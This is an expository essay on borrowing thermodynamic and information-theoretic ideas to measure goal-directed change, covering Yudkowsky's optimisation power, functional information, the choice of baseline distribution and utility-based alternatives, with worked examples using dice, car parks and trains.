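# Thermodynamic Analogies for Measuring Directed Change: From Optimisation Power to Cognitive Work

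## Work, entropy and information: the ideas being borrowed

Since the late 2000s, a number of writers on artificial intelligence and the theory of agents have borrowed the vocabulary of thermodynamics, the physics of heat, work and energy, to measure how much a system changes the world towards a goal. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees through a cold night. A person packs a suitcase so that it shuts. A language model (a program that produces text by predicting what comes next) answers a question, and the questioner acts differently as a result. In each case the outcome differs from what would have happened without the system, and it seems natural to ask by how much. An engineer can answer that kind of question about an engine, in joules. Whether anyone can answer it for the thermostat, the packer and the model depends on what makes the engineer's answer possible.

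### A gas and a piston

In physics, work is energy transferred in a form that could raise a weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Processing and Thermodynamic Entropy* starts from this idea. It describes a system that exchanges work by raising or lowering a weight, and exchanges heat through contact with heat baths, which are bodies so large that their temperature hardly changes.

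A cylinder holds one mole of an ideal gas (about 6 × 10²³ molecules) under a piston weighed down with sand. The cylinder stands in a tank of water, and both the gas and the water are at 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room. As someone removes the sand grain by grain, the gas slowly pushes the piston up until its volume has doubled. The work the gas does, which is force times distance added up over the stroke, is NkT ln 2, where N is the number of molecules, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. For this cylinder that is 1,729 joules, enough to lift 100 kilograms by about 1.76 metres. The gas does not cool, because heat flows in from the water. An ideal gas at constant temperature has constant energy, so the heat it absorbs must equal the work it does.

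That last step uses the first law of thermodynamics, the conservation of energy with heat included. In *What is Entropy?*, Baez (2024) writes it as dE = T dS − P dV, where T dS is the heat that enters the gas and P dV, pressure times the change in volume, is the work the gas does on the piston. S is thermodynamic entropy, which Rudolf Clausius defined in the nineteenth century. When a system takes in heat slowly enough to stay in equilibrium, its entropy rises by the heat divided by the temperature. Here the gas takes in 1,729 joules at 300 kelvin, so its entropy rises by 5.76 joules per kelvin. The water's entropy falls by the same amount.

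The gas can also expand without doing any work. If a thin partition confines it to one half of a closed cylinder and somebody pulls the partition out, the gas rushes into the empty half and ends in the same state as before, with the same temperature, volume and energy. Since entropy depends only on the state, it again rises by 5.76 joules per kelvin, but no weight is lifted and no heat leaves the water. The opportunity to get work from the expansion has been lost, and its size can be calculated from the free energy, F = E − TS. At a fixed temperature, the fall in F is the most work that anyone could get out of the change. F falls by 1,729 joules in both cases, but the gas does that much work only when it pushes the slow piston.

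Under the second law, the entropy of a closed system never decreases. The total entropy of the gas and water stayed constant in the slow-piston example and rose in the partition example. In Lord Kelvin's older wording, no process that returns to its starting point can have as its only result that heat leaves a bath and a weight goes up. The piston does not break this rule, because the gas has not returned to its starting point, and pushing it back takes at least the 1,729 joules. *The Laws of Thermodynamics and Limits on Engine Efficiency*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Virginia, gives the example of a ship that runs on heat drawn from the sea. Such a ship would satisfy the first law but violate the second. The second law cannot be deduced from the first, so it rests on experiment and observation. Baez writes more cautiously that it seems to hold widely, but that physicists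 still argue about the exact conditions.

An engine that runs in cycles therefore needs somewhere colder to put part of its heat. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Heat Engines* defines an engine's efficiency as work out divided by heat in. The entropy rule limits this efficiency to at most 1 − T(cold)/T(hot), so an engine running between baths at 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half the heat it takes in into work, whatever the engine contains.

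These results explain why work is such a useful quantity. The work done by a waterwheel, a horse and a turbine can be measured in a common unit, by the raising of a weight. The first law lets someone who has measured the change in a system's energy and the heat that went in find the work by subtraction, without knowing the mechanism. The second law sets limits on conversion that can be known before a machine is built. These calculations require a boundary between the system and its surroundings. In thermodynamics notes from Harvard University, the piston is usually part of the surroundings, though the gas and piston can equally well be counted together as the system. Moving the boundary changes where energy is counted, but the totals still balance. A proposed measure of directed change may offer a common unit without any equivalent of the first and second laws.

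### Bits, with an eight-sided die

The rest of the borrowed vocabulary comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study communication. A fair eight-sided die can illustrate the four quantities that matter here.

**Surprisal** is the negative logarithm of an event's probability, −log₂ p, in bits. On an eight-sided die, any particular face has probability 1/8 and a surprisal of 3 bits, while "seven or higher" has probability 1/4 and a surprisal of 2 bits. The probabilities of independent events multiply, and the logarithm makes their surprisals add. For example, rolling a particular face on each of two dice has probability 1/64 and a surprisal of 6 bits. Baez proves that only a logarithm both assigns more information to less likely events and makes the information from independent events add.

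**Shannon entropy** is the average surprisal of a whole distribution, H = −Σ p log₂ p. Every face of the fair die has a surprisal of 3 bits, so H is also 3 bits. If the die is loaded so that 8 comes up half the time and the other seven faces come up 1/14 of the time each, an 8 has a surprisal of 1 bit and any other face has log₂ 14, or about 3.81 bits. H is then about 2.40 bits, which means that someone who knows about the loading learns less from a roll on average.

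**Mutual information** is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If a friend looks at the fair die and reports only "odd" or "even", the eight possibilities shrink to four and entropy drops from 3 bits to 2, so the report carries 1 bit about the roll. If the friend is wrong one time in ten, the report carries only about 0.53 bits, a loss of almost half.

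**KL divergence** (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) measures how far one distribution, P, departs from another, Q. It is defined as D(P‖Q) = Σ p log₂(p/q), which is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each outcome is under P than under Q. With the loaded die as P and the fair one as Q, it is about 0.60 bits. Swapping the two gives about 0.46 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and anyone who quotes a value has to say which distribution came first. In the measures of directed change, Q is generally a baseline distribution, which gives the probabilities of outcomes if the system under study did nothing or took a default action.

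None of these formulas takes into account what the faces are worth. A die loaded towards 1 has the same entropy as one loaded equally towards 8, and the same KL divergence from the fair die, even if the player needs an 8. The electrical engineer Lent makes the general point in *Information and Entropy in Physical Systems* that information theory concerns the size of the container for a string of symbols, not what the string means or whether it is true. So a measure of change *towards a goal* has to get its direction from something other than these formulas.

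### One formula and two entropies

In statistical mechanics, which derives thermodynamics from the behaviour of molecules, the entropy of a physical system is S = −k Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each microstate, a complete specification of what every particle is doing. This formula differs from Shannon's H only in the constant k and the base of the logarithm. One bit corresponds to k ln 2, which *Combinatorial Information Theory* gives as 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin.

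The gas in the cylinder shows that the match goes beyond notation. When its volume doubles, each molecule could be in either half, so an observer lacks one more bit of information about each molecule. By Baez's conversion, one bit per molecule is 5.7631 joules per kelvin for a mole, the same value obtained above from heat and temperature alone. Baez's book builds up to a harder case, hydrogen gas at room temperature and pressure, where counting states gives 21.8 bits per molecule and measurements of heat give 22.7. He guesses that the gap of about 4% arises because real hydrogen molecules interact and the idealised molecules in the calculation do not.

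Sources disagree about whether the two entropies are the same thing. Lent, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, holds that thermodynamic entropy is a special case of Shannon's entropy, for a physical body in equilibrium with a heat bath. Attard (2024), in *Information vs Thermodynamic Entropy*, maintains that Shannon's quantity is different from thermodynamic entropy and unrelated to the second law. Lent also reports that the philosopher John Norton thinks it silly to treat unknown bits as if they were a gas. The shared name has not helped. Shannon had planned to use "uncertainty", according to a recollection reprinted in *Physics of complex systems* (2022), until the mathematician John von Neumann recommended "entropy", partly because "no one knows what entropy really is".

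Part of this disagreement is about words, and an example from Baez resolves most of it. A car's licence plate with seven letters or digits carries about 36 bits if all combinations are equally likely. The 150 grams of aluminium it is made of has an entropy of about 160 joules per kelvin, or 1.6 × 10²⁵ bits. The same mathematics covers both numbers, but the 36 bits make no practical difference to a chemist who dissolves the plate in acid. Baez uses the example to show that information and entropy are related. He is right about the aluminium, where the probabilities range over microstates and come with energies and a temperature, but Attard's point holds for the writing. Shannon entropy applies to any distribution, and no law says that the entropy of licence numbers, taken alone, must rise. A clerk could lower it by issuing the same number all day. The second law requires only that entropy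 rise somewhere, as it does through the clerk's metabolism.

The things people and machines steer, such as the contents of a suitcase or the answer to a question, are nearly always like the number on the plate. Shannon's formula applies to them, but that doesn't mean the second law does.

It is also unclear whose probabilities should go into the entropy formula. The philosopher Myrvold (2023), in *Two Sciences Called "Thermodynamics"*, imagines an angel who tells you the exact state of a system without touching it, and asks whether the system's entropy has fallen. Some people think it obviously has, and others find the idea absurd. *The physics of forgetting* takes the first view. For a single molecule in a box with a partition down the middle, an observer who does not know which side the molecule is on calculates an entropy of k ln 2, while an observer who does know calculates zero. Daniel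 C, who writes on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, finds this puzzling, since entropy is supposed to capture a capacity to do work, and that capacity should not depend on what a bystander believes. The puzzle shrinks a little once the observer acts, because someone who knows which side the molecule is on can attach a weight to the partition accordingly and gain work, which the ignorant observer cannot reliably do. Measures of directed change have the same problem with the baseline distribution, because two analysts with different baselines will assign different numbers of bits to the same thermostat.

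### Two claims to keep apart

The physicist Erwin Schrödinger wrote in *What is Life?* (1944) that living things feed on "negative entropy", though in a later edition he named free energy as the true source. Léon Brillouin shortened the phrase to "negentropy" and argued in the 1950s that every bit an observer gains by measurement requires at least kT ln 2 of energy. Later physicists revised this claim.

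Two different ideas come from this. The first is a literal physical limit on information processing. Its standard form is Landauer's bound: erasing information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how this principle came to be accepted as fundamental to the thermodynamics of computation. The second idea is an analogy in which goal-directed change is a quantity that behaves like work.

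The die shows how the literal and analogical claims differ. Setting a die whose face nobody knows to 8 removes 3 bits of uncertainty. According to the literal claim, this must release at least about 8.6 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at 300 kelvin. Lifting a five-gram die by a centimetre to turn it takes more than 10¹⁶ times as much energy. The minimum heat would also be the same for setting the die to 1. Similarly, two thermostats could have identical chips, with one wired backwards so that it heats the room when the room is already hot. Both erase the same number of bits in an hour, so Landauer's bound assigns both the same minimum heat. Only one of them keeps the room at 20 degrees, which is the difference the analogical claim is about.

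Discussions of cognitive work sometimes conflate it with physical work. *Cognitive Work and AI Safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses "cognitive work" to mean directed changes in the world's information content that are unlikely to occur by chance. A sceptical commenter asked what laws govern cognitive work as the laws of thermodynamics govern ordinary work. In the discussion, the essay's author insisted that cognitive work "is literally work". Another commenter argued that training a model reduces entropy and so requires some minimum of physical work. That may well be right, but the minimum energy needed to train a model does not measure what its answers go on to change.

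The analogical claim therefore needs its own evidence, and the features that make physical work useful suggest what it requires: a unit, an accounting identity and a limit on conversion. The logarithm supplies the unit. Optimisation power, the simplest of the proposed measures, is the surprisal, under the baseline, of doing at least as well as the system did. A player who wants a high number and turns an eight-sided die to 7 scores 2 bits, because a fair roll gives 7 or 8 a quarter of the time. The logarithm does not supply the accounting identity or the limit on conversion. Someone has to prove these for directed change or find them by measurement, as Carnot's successors did for heat.

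## Counting how small a target was hit

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed optimisation power in an October 2008 blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power*. He starts from the idea that a powerful intelligence steers the world towards outcomes that rank high in its preferences. He measures this steering by how small a target the system hit, compared with the whole space of possible outcomes.

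The calculation needs a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better without giving distances between them, and a measure over the outcome space, the set of possible end states. Suppose a car park has eight spaces in a row, and a driver who wants to walk as little as possible ends up in the second closest to the door. The ranking is by distance from the door. The next step is to add up the baseline probabilities of every outcome at least as good as the one that happened. If a driver with no preference would be equally likely to take any of the eight spaces, the closest and second closest together have a probability of 2/8. The negative base-2 logarithm of 1/4 is 2 bits. As a formula,

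OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x),

where P is the baseline distribution. The closest space would have scored 3 bits and the fourth closest 1 bit. The farthest scores 0, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst one.

When there are finitely many outcomes, Yudkowsky suggests counting them. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a LessWrong post that compares several such measures, instead uses the baseline distribution, which it calls the "default distribution". The choice makes a large difference in the car park. At midday other drivers have usually taken the best spaces, so someone who pulls into whatever is free might get the closest space with probability 1/64, the second closest with probability 3/64 and each of the other six with probability 10/64. In the evening, when the car park is nearly empty, the same driver might get the closest space with probability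 1/2, the second closest with probability 1/4 and each of the others with probability 1/24.

| Space taken | All equally likely | Midday baseline | Evening baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 3 bits | 6 bits | 1 bit |
| Second closest | 2 bits | 4 bits | 0.42 bits |
| Third closest | 1.42 bits | 2.19 bits | 0.34 bits |
| Farthest | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Outcomes can also tie. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), Alex Altair, who works on the theory of agents, ranks the results of three coin flips by the number of heads. Three heads score 3 bits. Two heads score 1 bit, since half of the eight possible sequences have at least two, and one head scores only 0.19 bits. Near the top of the ranking, a small miss lowers the score a lot. With ten coins, ten heads score 10 bits and nine heads score 6.54.

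An action rarely guarantees its outcome, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives each action the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the action makes them. Setting off early might get the driver the closest space half the time, the second closest a quarter of the time and the farthest a quarter of the time. If all spaces are equally likely under the baseline, the average is ½ × 3 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 0 = 2 bits, the same score as a guaranteed second-closest space. Whether a sensible driver would be indifferent between the two depends on how bad the farthest space is. A ranking does not include this information, which measures based on utilities try to add.

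These averages also show that a system scores above zero on average even without steering, because 0 bits marks the worst possible result. A driver who picks one of the eight spaces at random averages 1.09 bits. If the outcomes form a continuous range, the average score under the baseline is 1.44 bits, whatever the baseline is. Altair notes that the median state scores one bit and would prefer the average state to score zero. He addresses this with "relative optimisation", the score of a later state minus the score of an earlier one. A system that stays where it is then scores zero, and one that slips down the ranking scores below zero. He compares this to voltage, which has meaning only between two points.

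Gains in relative optimisation over successive stages add up to the total gain, which looks like a start on the accounting that makes physical work so useful. But relative optimisation resembles a fall in free energy more than it resembles work, because it depends only on the first and last states. It could not distinguish the gas that pushed the slow piston from the gas that rushed into the empty half and did no work. Scores from separate tasks, unlike joules, don't always add up. If two players each want a high number and each turn an eight-sided die to 7, they score 2 bits apiece, or 4 bits together. A single player who wants a high total and turns both dice to 7 scores only 3.42 bits, because six of the 64 possible results total at least 14.

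### Blind tries

A score of b bits means that a random draw from the baseline has probability 2^−b of doing at least as well, so blind search would need 2^b draws on average to match the result. The driver's 2 bits correspond to four draws, 10 bits to about a thousand and 40 bits to about a trillion. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because real achievements would take far more draws than that. Randomly shuffling the letters of a book, for example, would take many more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

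The number of tries applies to blind search and gives little information about how the system reached the target. A child can put a shuffled pack of 52 cards into one particular order in a few minutes, but this scores 226 bits because there are about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders.

One can also reverse the calculation and estimate the number of tries from the quality of the result. Suppose a system draws N outcomes at random from the baseline and keeps the best. Let u be the share of the baseline that is worse than the outcome it kept. The chance that all N draws fall below u is u^N, so the position of the best draw has probability density N·u^(N−1), which is the Beta(N, 1) distribution. With u fixed at its observed value, this density is the likelihood of N, which peaks at N = −1/ln u. For an outcome at the edge of the top 1/1024 of the baseline, the peak is at about 1,023.5, compared with 2¹⁰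 = 1,024 from the simple formula.

Unlike the simple formula, the likelihood gives an error bar. In this example, every N from about 240 to about 2,700 has at least half the likelihood of the best estimate. A score of 10 bits from a single outcome is therefore compatible with about 7.9 to 11.4 bits of ability. The range is about as wide for any other high score, but it narrows with repeated outcomes.

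If the outcomes are discrete, the likelihood is a difference between two powers. For the second best of eight it is (7/8)^N − (6/8)^N, which is largest at N = 5, slightly more than the four tries that 2 bits suggest. For the best of eight it is 1 − (7/8)^N, which keeps rising as N grows. The car park is therefore too easy a test to distinguish a driver who is only just good enough to find the closest space from one who could find one space in a million. The estimate also assumes that the system works as though it picks the best of several random draws. Engineers do this when they sample several answers from a language model and keep the best, but for most systems N is only an equivalent number of tries.

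Yudkowsky also interprets the bits as how surprised an observer would be by the outcome if there were no optimiser, which would make a highly optimised outcome strong evidence that one exists. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values, because evidence depends on how probable the outcome is under both hypotheses. If any optimiser present would be sure to score at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence *against* an optimiser, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 times. The objection is correct. A high score makes chance a poor explanation, but the case for an optimiser also requires an estimate of how likely it was to produce that particular result.

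Another difficulty arises if nobody knows the preferences in advance. Thirty coin flips give some jumbled string of heads and tails, and a mind that wanted exactly that string would have scored 30 bits. When a commenter raised a similar worry about Altair's draft, Altair replied that, in general, one can take whatever path a system followed, declare that path to be the ranking, and conclude that the system is a strong optimiser. Yudkowsky answers that a hypothesis about a goal must shorten the description of what happens. Naming the jumbled string takes about 30 bits, so the supposed goal saves nothing, while "all heads" is much shorter than the 30 results it predicts. But "the coin always comes up heads" is just as short and mentions no goal, and Yudkowsky accepts that such a description should be preferred. He thinks goals become useful in a description when an observer can predict the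 final outcome but not the steps leading to it. This is a sensible rule for choosing a ranking, though it makes the answer depend on what the observer can predict.

### Work or power?

Optimisation power, as Yudkowsky defined it, is an amount, whereas power in physics is a rate, work divided by time, measured in joules per second. A driver who takes the second closest parking space after one minute scores 2 bits, and so does a driver who circles for ten minutes before taking it. If the analogy with physics holds at all, those bits correspond to work rather than power.

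The research group Dovetail, which studies the foundations of agency, tries to fix the terminology. *Optimization*, a page of its wiki, measures changes of state in "bits of optimisation" and uses "optimisation power" to mean optimisation per unit time. The first driver's power is then 2 bits per minute, and the second driver's is 0.2. This usage is far from standard. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, for example, follows Yudkowsky in calling the amount itself "optimisation power". In *About this wiki*, Altair says that he wrote the pages himself and that readers should take their statements about optimisation as the group's opinion.

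Some readers have confused optimization power with the effort spent on a search. One early commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the measure ignored the number of trials, which most ways of judging a search method include, and wondered why it wasn't called a "factor". Another reader returned to the post later and admitted to having thought sloppily about power and effort for years. That reader described power as the effect others can observe without caring how a mind works inside, and effort as dependent on the search method and the resources each step uses. Yudkowsky's number measures only the effect, and dividing it by time or energy is a separate step.

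Yudkowsky himself compares the number to entropy. He imagines a switch, whose position nobody knows, that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing it to the good position means moving one bit of entropy somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. People care about the switch and not the photon, so the world has become more ordered relative to their preferences, though its physical entropy has not fallen. He adds that if people cared about every variable in the universe in the same way, the second law would make optimisation impossible.

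The two kinds of bit give the same count for the switch but not for the eight-sided die. The switch has two positions and only one is good, so forcing it to the good position removes one bit of uncertainty and also scores one bit. Setting the die to 7 or to 1 removes the same 3 bits of uncertainty, but a player who wants a high number scores 2 bits for the 7 and none for the 1.

### The same formula in biology

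Biologists had reached the same formula five years before Yudkowsky's post. In 2003 Jack Szostak proposed "functional information" as a measure of complexity for molecules such as RNA, based on what a molecule does and not on how intricate it looks. Hazen, Szostak and two colleagues developed the idea in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007). They start with all the possible configurations of a system, such as the 4¹⁰⁰ possible RNA strands of 100 units, and a degree of function E, such as how strongly a strand binds to a target molecule. The functional information is

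I(E) = −log₂ F(E),

where F(E) is the fraction of all configurations that function at least as well as E. This is optimisation power with degree of function as the ranking and all configurations equally likely.

Hazen and colleagues give the example of a ten-letter message telling a fire department about a house on fire at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. "FIREONMAIN" would work, and so would some misspelled versions. They guess that about 1,000 sequences would bring a fire engine quickly to roughly the right place. There are 26¹⁰, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴, possible sequences, so a working message carries −log₂(1,000/26¹⁰) ≈ 37 bits (they print 36). The 1,000 is a rough, untested estimate, but the logarithm limits the effect of an error in it. If the true number were 10,000, the answer would fall only to 33.7 bits.

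One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought his measure mainly reflected the size of the problem space. For example, someone who has to write the smallest possible number on a form with ten boxes fills it with zeros and scores 33 bits. On a form with twenty boxes, the same person scores 66 bits for an equally obvious answer. But a larger space raises the score only when the extra possibilities are mostly worse than the result achieved. Hazen and colleagues point out that any message beginning "FIREATMAINSTANDMAPLEST" would bring the fire engine, whatever letters came after it. Adding more letters at the end multiplies the working messages and the possible messages by the same factor, so the fraction of messages that work stays the same, and so does the score.

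To calculate functional information exactly, a researcher must know every possible configuration and its degree of function. Letter sequences are easy to list, but it is hard to say how well each one would work. For RNA, a laboratory can measure how strongly a given strand binds, but according to the 2007 paper, the technology of the time could not measure every strand in a random pool of about 10¹⁴.

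In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) propose that the functional information of a system increases if many of its configurations undergo selection for some function. They present this as a law of nature alongside the second law of thermodynamics, and it would cover stars and minerals as well as living things. It is the closest anyone in this literature has come to proposing a law for bits of directed change.

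As it stands, the law is weaker than the comparison suggests. Much of it is true by definition, because a process that keeps the configurations that function better will leave survivors that function better, and functional information is defined to rise with function. Wong and colleagues also count an expansion of the possibility space as a way for functional information to increase, so an unchanged enzyme could gain bits because new, useless alternatives to it had become possible. This is the same effect the commenter complained of, and here it is part of the law. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet calculate functional information for most complex evolving systems, which makes the law hard to test. Unlike the laws of thermodynamics, it includes no conserved quantity and no limit on how much function a given input can produce.

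William Dembski and Robert Marks, who defend intelligent design, use a closely related quantity called active information. They define it as log₂(q/p), where p is the probability that uniform blind sampling finds a target and q is the probability that a better search finds it. A search that found a working ten-letter fire message half the time would have about 36 bits of active information. Dembski and Marks argue that this information must come from outside the search. Critics object to using uniform sampling as the baseline. Evolution makes small changes to sequences that already work, and similar molecules tend to behave in similar ways, so sampling in nature would not be uniform even without a designer. The 36 bits may mean only that uniform sampling was the wrong baseline. Yudkowsky's measure uses the same arithmetic, so it is open to the same objection.

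### Two buttons and a solved game

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* described a person with two buttons, one that produces the best possible world by that person's standards and one that produces a taco. Pressing either button takes the same effort, but the first scores vastly more bits, which the commenter thought was wrong. The commenter had similar doubts about a person who wants nothing more than to watch television at home and so achieves a top-ranked outcome every evening.

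Part of the trouble is that the commenter wants a measure of difficulty. A reader had already asked for this in the discussion of Yudkowsky's own post, where he thought that finding the highest peak in a mountain range should count for more than climbing a single hill, even if the two targets were equally small. Yudkowsky replied that this would measure effort, while he was measuring only the size of the target. What is easy for one kind of search may be very hard for another. He gave the example of checkers, which a program can now play with provably correct moves from the starting position. If effort were what counted, playing checkers would now require no optimisation, since the program's moves follow with certainty. He regarded that as absurd, and other commenters agreed that a problem still needs optimisation after somebody has found a method for solving it.

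This is a fair defence of a measure of effects, and physical work behaves similarly. A person who pushes hard against a wall gets tired and does no work on it. But physics can also account for cases like the button, where a small action has a large effect. A hiker who sets off an avalanche with a nudge does very little work, and a physicist can trace the rest of the energy to the height of the snow. By contrast, the formula for optimisation power has no rule for dividing the bits between the person who built the button that makes the best possible world and the person who pressed it.

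Changing the baseline can do some of that job. If the baseline is a person who presses one of the two buttons at random, the ideal world scores 1 bit and the taco scores 0. The vast score appears only under a baseline without the buttons, and then it seems natural to credit most of it to the person who built them. The commenter's other examples work the same way. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so a baseline that accounts for location will give the desert taco more bits.

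Yudkowsky noticed the same question of credit in Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers optimised once, by building Deep Blue, and the wins then came without further effort from them, but the machine had to solve a new problem in every game. An analyst can therefore count the bits once for the program or again for each game. This choice changes the total, whereas moving the boundary between a gas and its piston does not.

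He also thinks a hidden baseline explains some of the disagreement about progress in AI. People tend to treat solutions that are obvious to them as already probable, so a machine that finds one seems to have done nothing. But a chimpanzee might never find the same solution, and measured against random noise it could score many bits.

### The problem of the baseline

Garrett Baker, another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, objected to having a prior in the definition at all. This seemed to him to imply that someone who learns more about an agent's inner workings should find its results less optimised. Someone who wrote an optimisation algorithm, and so knew where it would end up, would have to say that it was not optimising.

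A reply in the same discussion uses the example of a robot that tidies rooms. Its owner puts the probability that the room would be tidy without the robot at 1/2048. The robot tidies the room, which scores −log₂(1/2048) = 11 bits. The score would still be 11 bits if the owner knew every line of the robot's code, because the probability assumes the robot is absent. If the owner became more certain that the room would have stayed untidy without the robot, the score would go up.

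That answers Baker's original worry, but the last step of the reply raises another problem. If the owner thinks the chance of a tidy room without the robot is one in a million, the robot scores about 20 bits for tidying it. If the owner is certain the room would be untidy, the score is infinite. The more predictable the world is without the robot, the more the score depends on tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

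The same commenter suggested that anyone who dislikes imaginary worlds can instead think of a controlled experiment that records what happens to the messy room with the robot, then sets the room up the same way and records what happens without it. The baseline could then be observed, but this is practical only for small scores. If 3,000 trials without the robot never produce a tidy room, the experimenter can be about 95% confident that the probability is below one in a thousand, and so that the robot scores at least 10 bits. Confirming a score of 40 bits would take trillions of trials. The experimenter also has to decide what may differ between trials. If each one starts from exactly the same mess, with the same draughts and the same people passing through, the result may be the same every time, and there will be no probabilities from which to calculate a score.

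The commenter with the two buttons saw these difficulties as symptoms of a larger one. To say that a taco is less likely in the desert, an analyst must already know what makes some things harder to achieve than others, which is what the measure was supposed to reveal. Choosing the default distribution is then "the entire problem". Altair's examples in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* show how widely that choice can vary. Space probes land on a cloudy planet and roll to the bottom of a crater. This is surprising, and counts as optimisation, to someone who expected them to stay where they landed, but it is hardly surprising to someone who knew about the crater. A rocket brings samples from the same planet back to Earth. The baseline could treat every point in the space around the two planets as equally likely, or every outcome that releases the same amount of fuel energy, or only the orbits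 that pass through the launch site with that energy. Altair accepts that there is not always an objective choice, and that the more one assumes about the system, the less surprising its success becomes. In *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, he sketches a further measure, "counterfactual optimization", for systems that would have moved up or down the ranking anyway.

Simply counting outcomes also assumes a baseline, and often a bad one. Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and an enormous number in which they break in different ways. Anything would then score a huge number of bits for leaving physics intact. *Order-theoretic optimization*, another page of the Dovetail wiki, explains that a ranking of outcomes is enough to tell whether a system is moving up, but that comparing how strongly two systems optimise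 typically takes something more, such as a probability measure or a utility function.

Wong and colleagues argue that functional information depends on context but is not subjective, because a researcher can specify the context objectively. Two analysts who use the same ranking and the same baseline will indeed get the same number of bits, and they can use this measure to compare two drivers or two robots on the same task, but they still need some other way to choose the baseline.

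Changing the baseline also stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others, whereas changing which point in a circuit counts as zero volts leaves the voltage differences the same. In the car park, the gap between the closest space and the second closest is 1 bit if all spaces are equally likely, 2 bits at midday and 0.58 bits in the evening. The order of the outcomes stays the same as long as every outcome has some probability, but the analyst chose that order at the start.

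## Measures that use how much better, not only which is better

Yudkowsky's optimisation power uses only the ranking of outcomes. Suppose a traveller wants to get home as early as possible, and someone who ignores the timetable is equally likely to catch any of the three evening trains. The trains leave at 6:00, 6:30 and 11:00 on weekdays, and at 6:00, 10:30 and 11:00 on Sundays. The middle train is nearly as good as the best one on a weekday and nearly as bad as the worst one on a Sunday, but optimisation power gives it −log₂(2/3), or 0.58 bits, on both days. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, suggests that the second best of three outcomes should count for more when it is almost as good as the best.

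The missing information matters most when an action has an uncertain result. Suppose one weekday plan is certain to get the traveller onto the 6:30, and another gives an equal chance of the 6:00 or the 11:00. The ranking measure gives the safe plan 0.58 bits and the gamble 0.79, although the gamble gets the traveller home two hours later on average. The score can also change abruptly, because if the railway moves the weekday 11:00 earlier a minute at a time, the 6:30 scores 0.58 bits until the last train also leaves at 6:30, when its score drops to 0. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) prove that both failures occur, using similar examples, in *Optimisation Measures*.

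### Utilities have no fixed scale

A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the action makes each outcome. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. If the traveller values every half-hour at home equally, a train's utility can be the number of half-hours by which it arrives before the 11:00 train. The three trains then have utilities of 10, 9 and 0 on weekdays and 10, 1 and 0 on Sundays.

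The theorem does not fix the scale or zero point of the utilities. Counting hours before midnight gives the weekday trains 6, 5.5 and 1, and these numbers describe the same preferences. Only ratios of differences between utilities stay the same when the scale and zero point change. With either set of numbers, the 6:30 is nine-tenths of the way from the 11:00 to the 6:00, so the traveller would accept a 90% chance of the 6:00 and a 10% chance of the 11:00 in exchange for the 6:30.

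The size of the obvious measure, the rise in expected utility over the baseline, therefore depends on the unit of utility. The weekday baseline averages 6.33 half-hours, so catching the 6:30 is a gain of 2.67 if utility is counted in half-hours and 1.33 if it is counted in hours.

Altair (2012) ran into this problem in *Mathematical measures of optimization power*. He wanted a measure that is positive whenever expected utility rises, and he wanted a constant amount of optimisation power to make expected utility grow exponentially. So he divided the rate of change of expected utility by the absolute value of expected utility. For a single step from the baseline to the 6:30, the corresponding ratio is 2.67/6.33, or 0.42. This ratio doesn't depend on the scale of utility, but it still depends on the zero point, since counting hours before midnight gives 0.32. Altair found the absolute value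 ad hoc and disliked that the ratio blows up when expected utility is zero. He suggested that utility might have a natural zero, the condition of having no resources to do anything. That may suit an organism or an AI that needs energy to run, but it is hard to see how it would set the zero point for a choice of trains.

A commenter, AlexMennen, proposed dividing instead by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the expected utilities of the agent's available options. This gives an ordinary standard score from statistics. With one option per train, the middle train scores +0.59 on a weekday and −0.59 on a Sunday, regardless of the units and zero point of the utility scale. The measure distinguishes the two days, though Altair had asked for a great deal more.

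### Counting from the worst outcome

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to keep the logarithm. They replaced the share of baseline probability in Yudkowsky's formula with a share of baseline expected utility, counted upwards from the worst outcome:

score(x) = −log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(worst)) over outcomes y at least as good as x, divided by the same sum over all outcomes ].

Here p is the baseline. Changing the scale or zero point of u does not change the score. But the measure gives poor results for the trains. The 6:00 scores −log₂(10/19), or 0.93 bits, on a weekday and −log₂(10/11), or 0.14 bits, on a Sunday, so the best train scores lower on the day when missing it is worse. The middle train scores 0 on both days, because the worst train adds nothing to either sum, so the formula cannot make the distinction it was meant to make.

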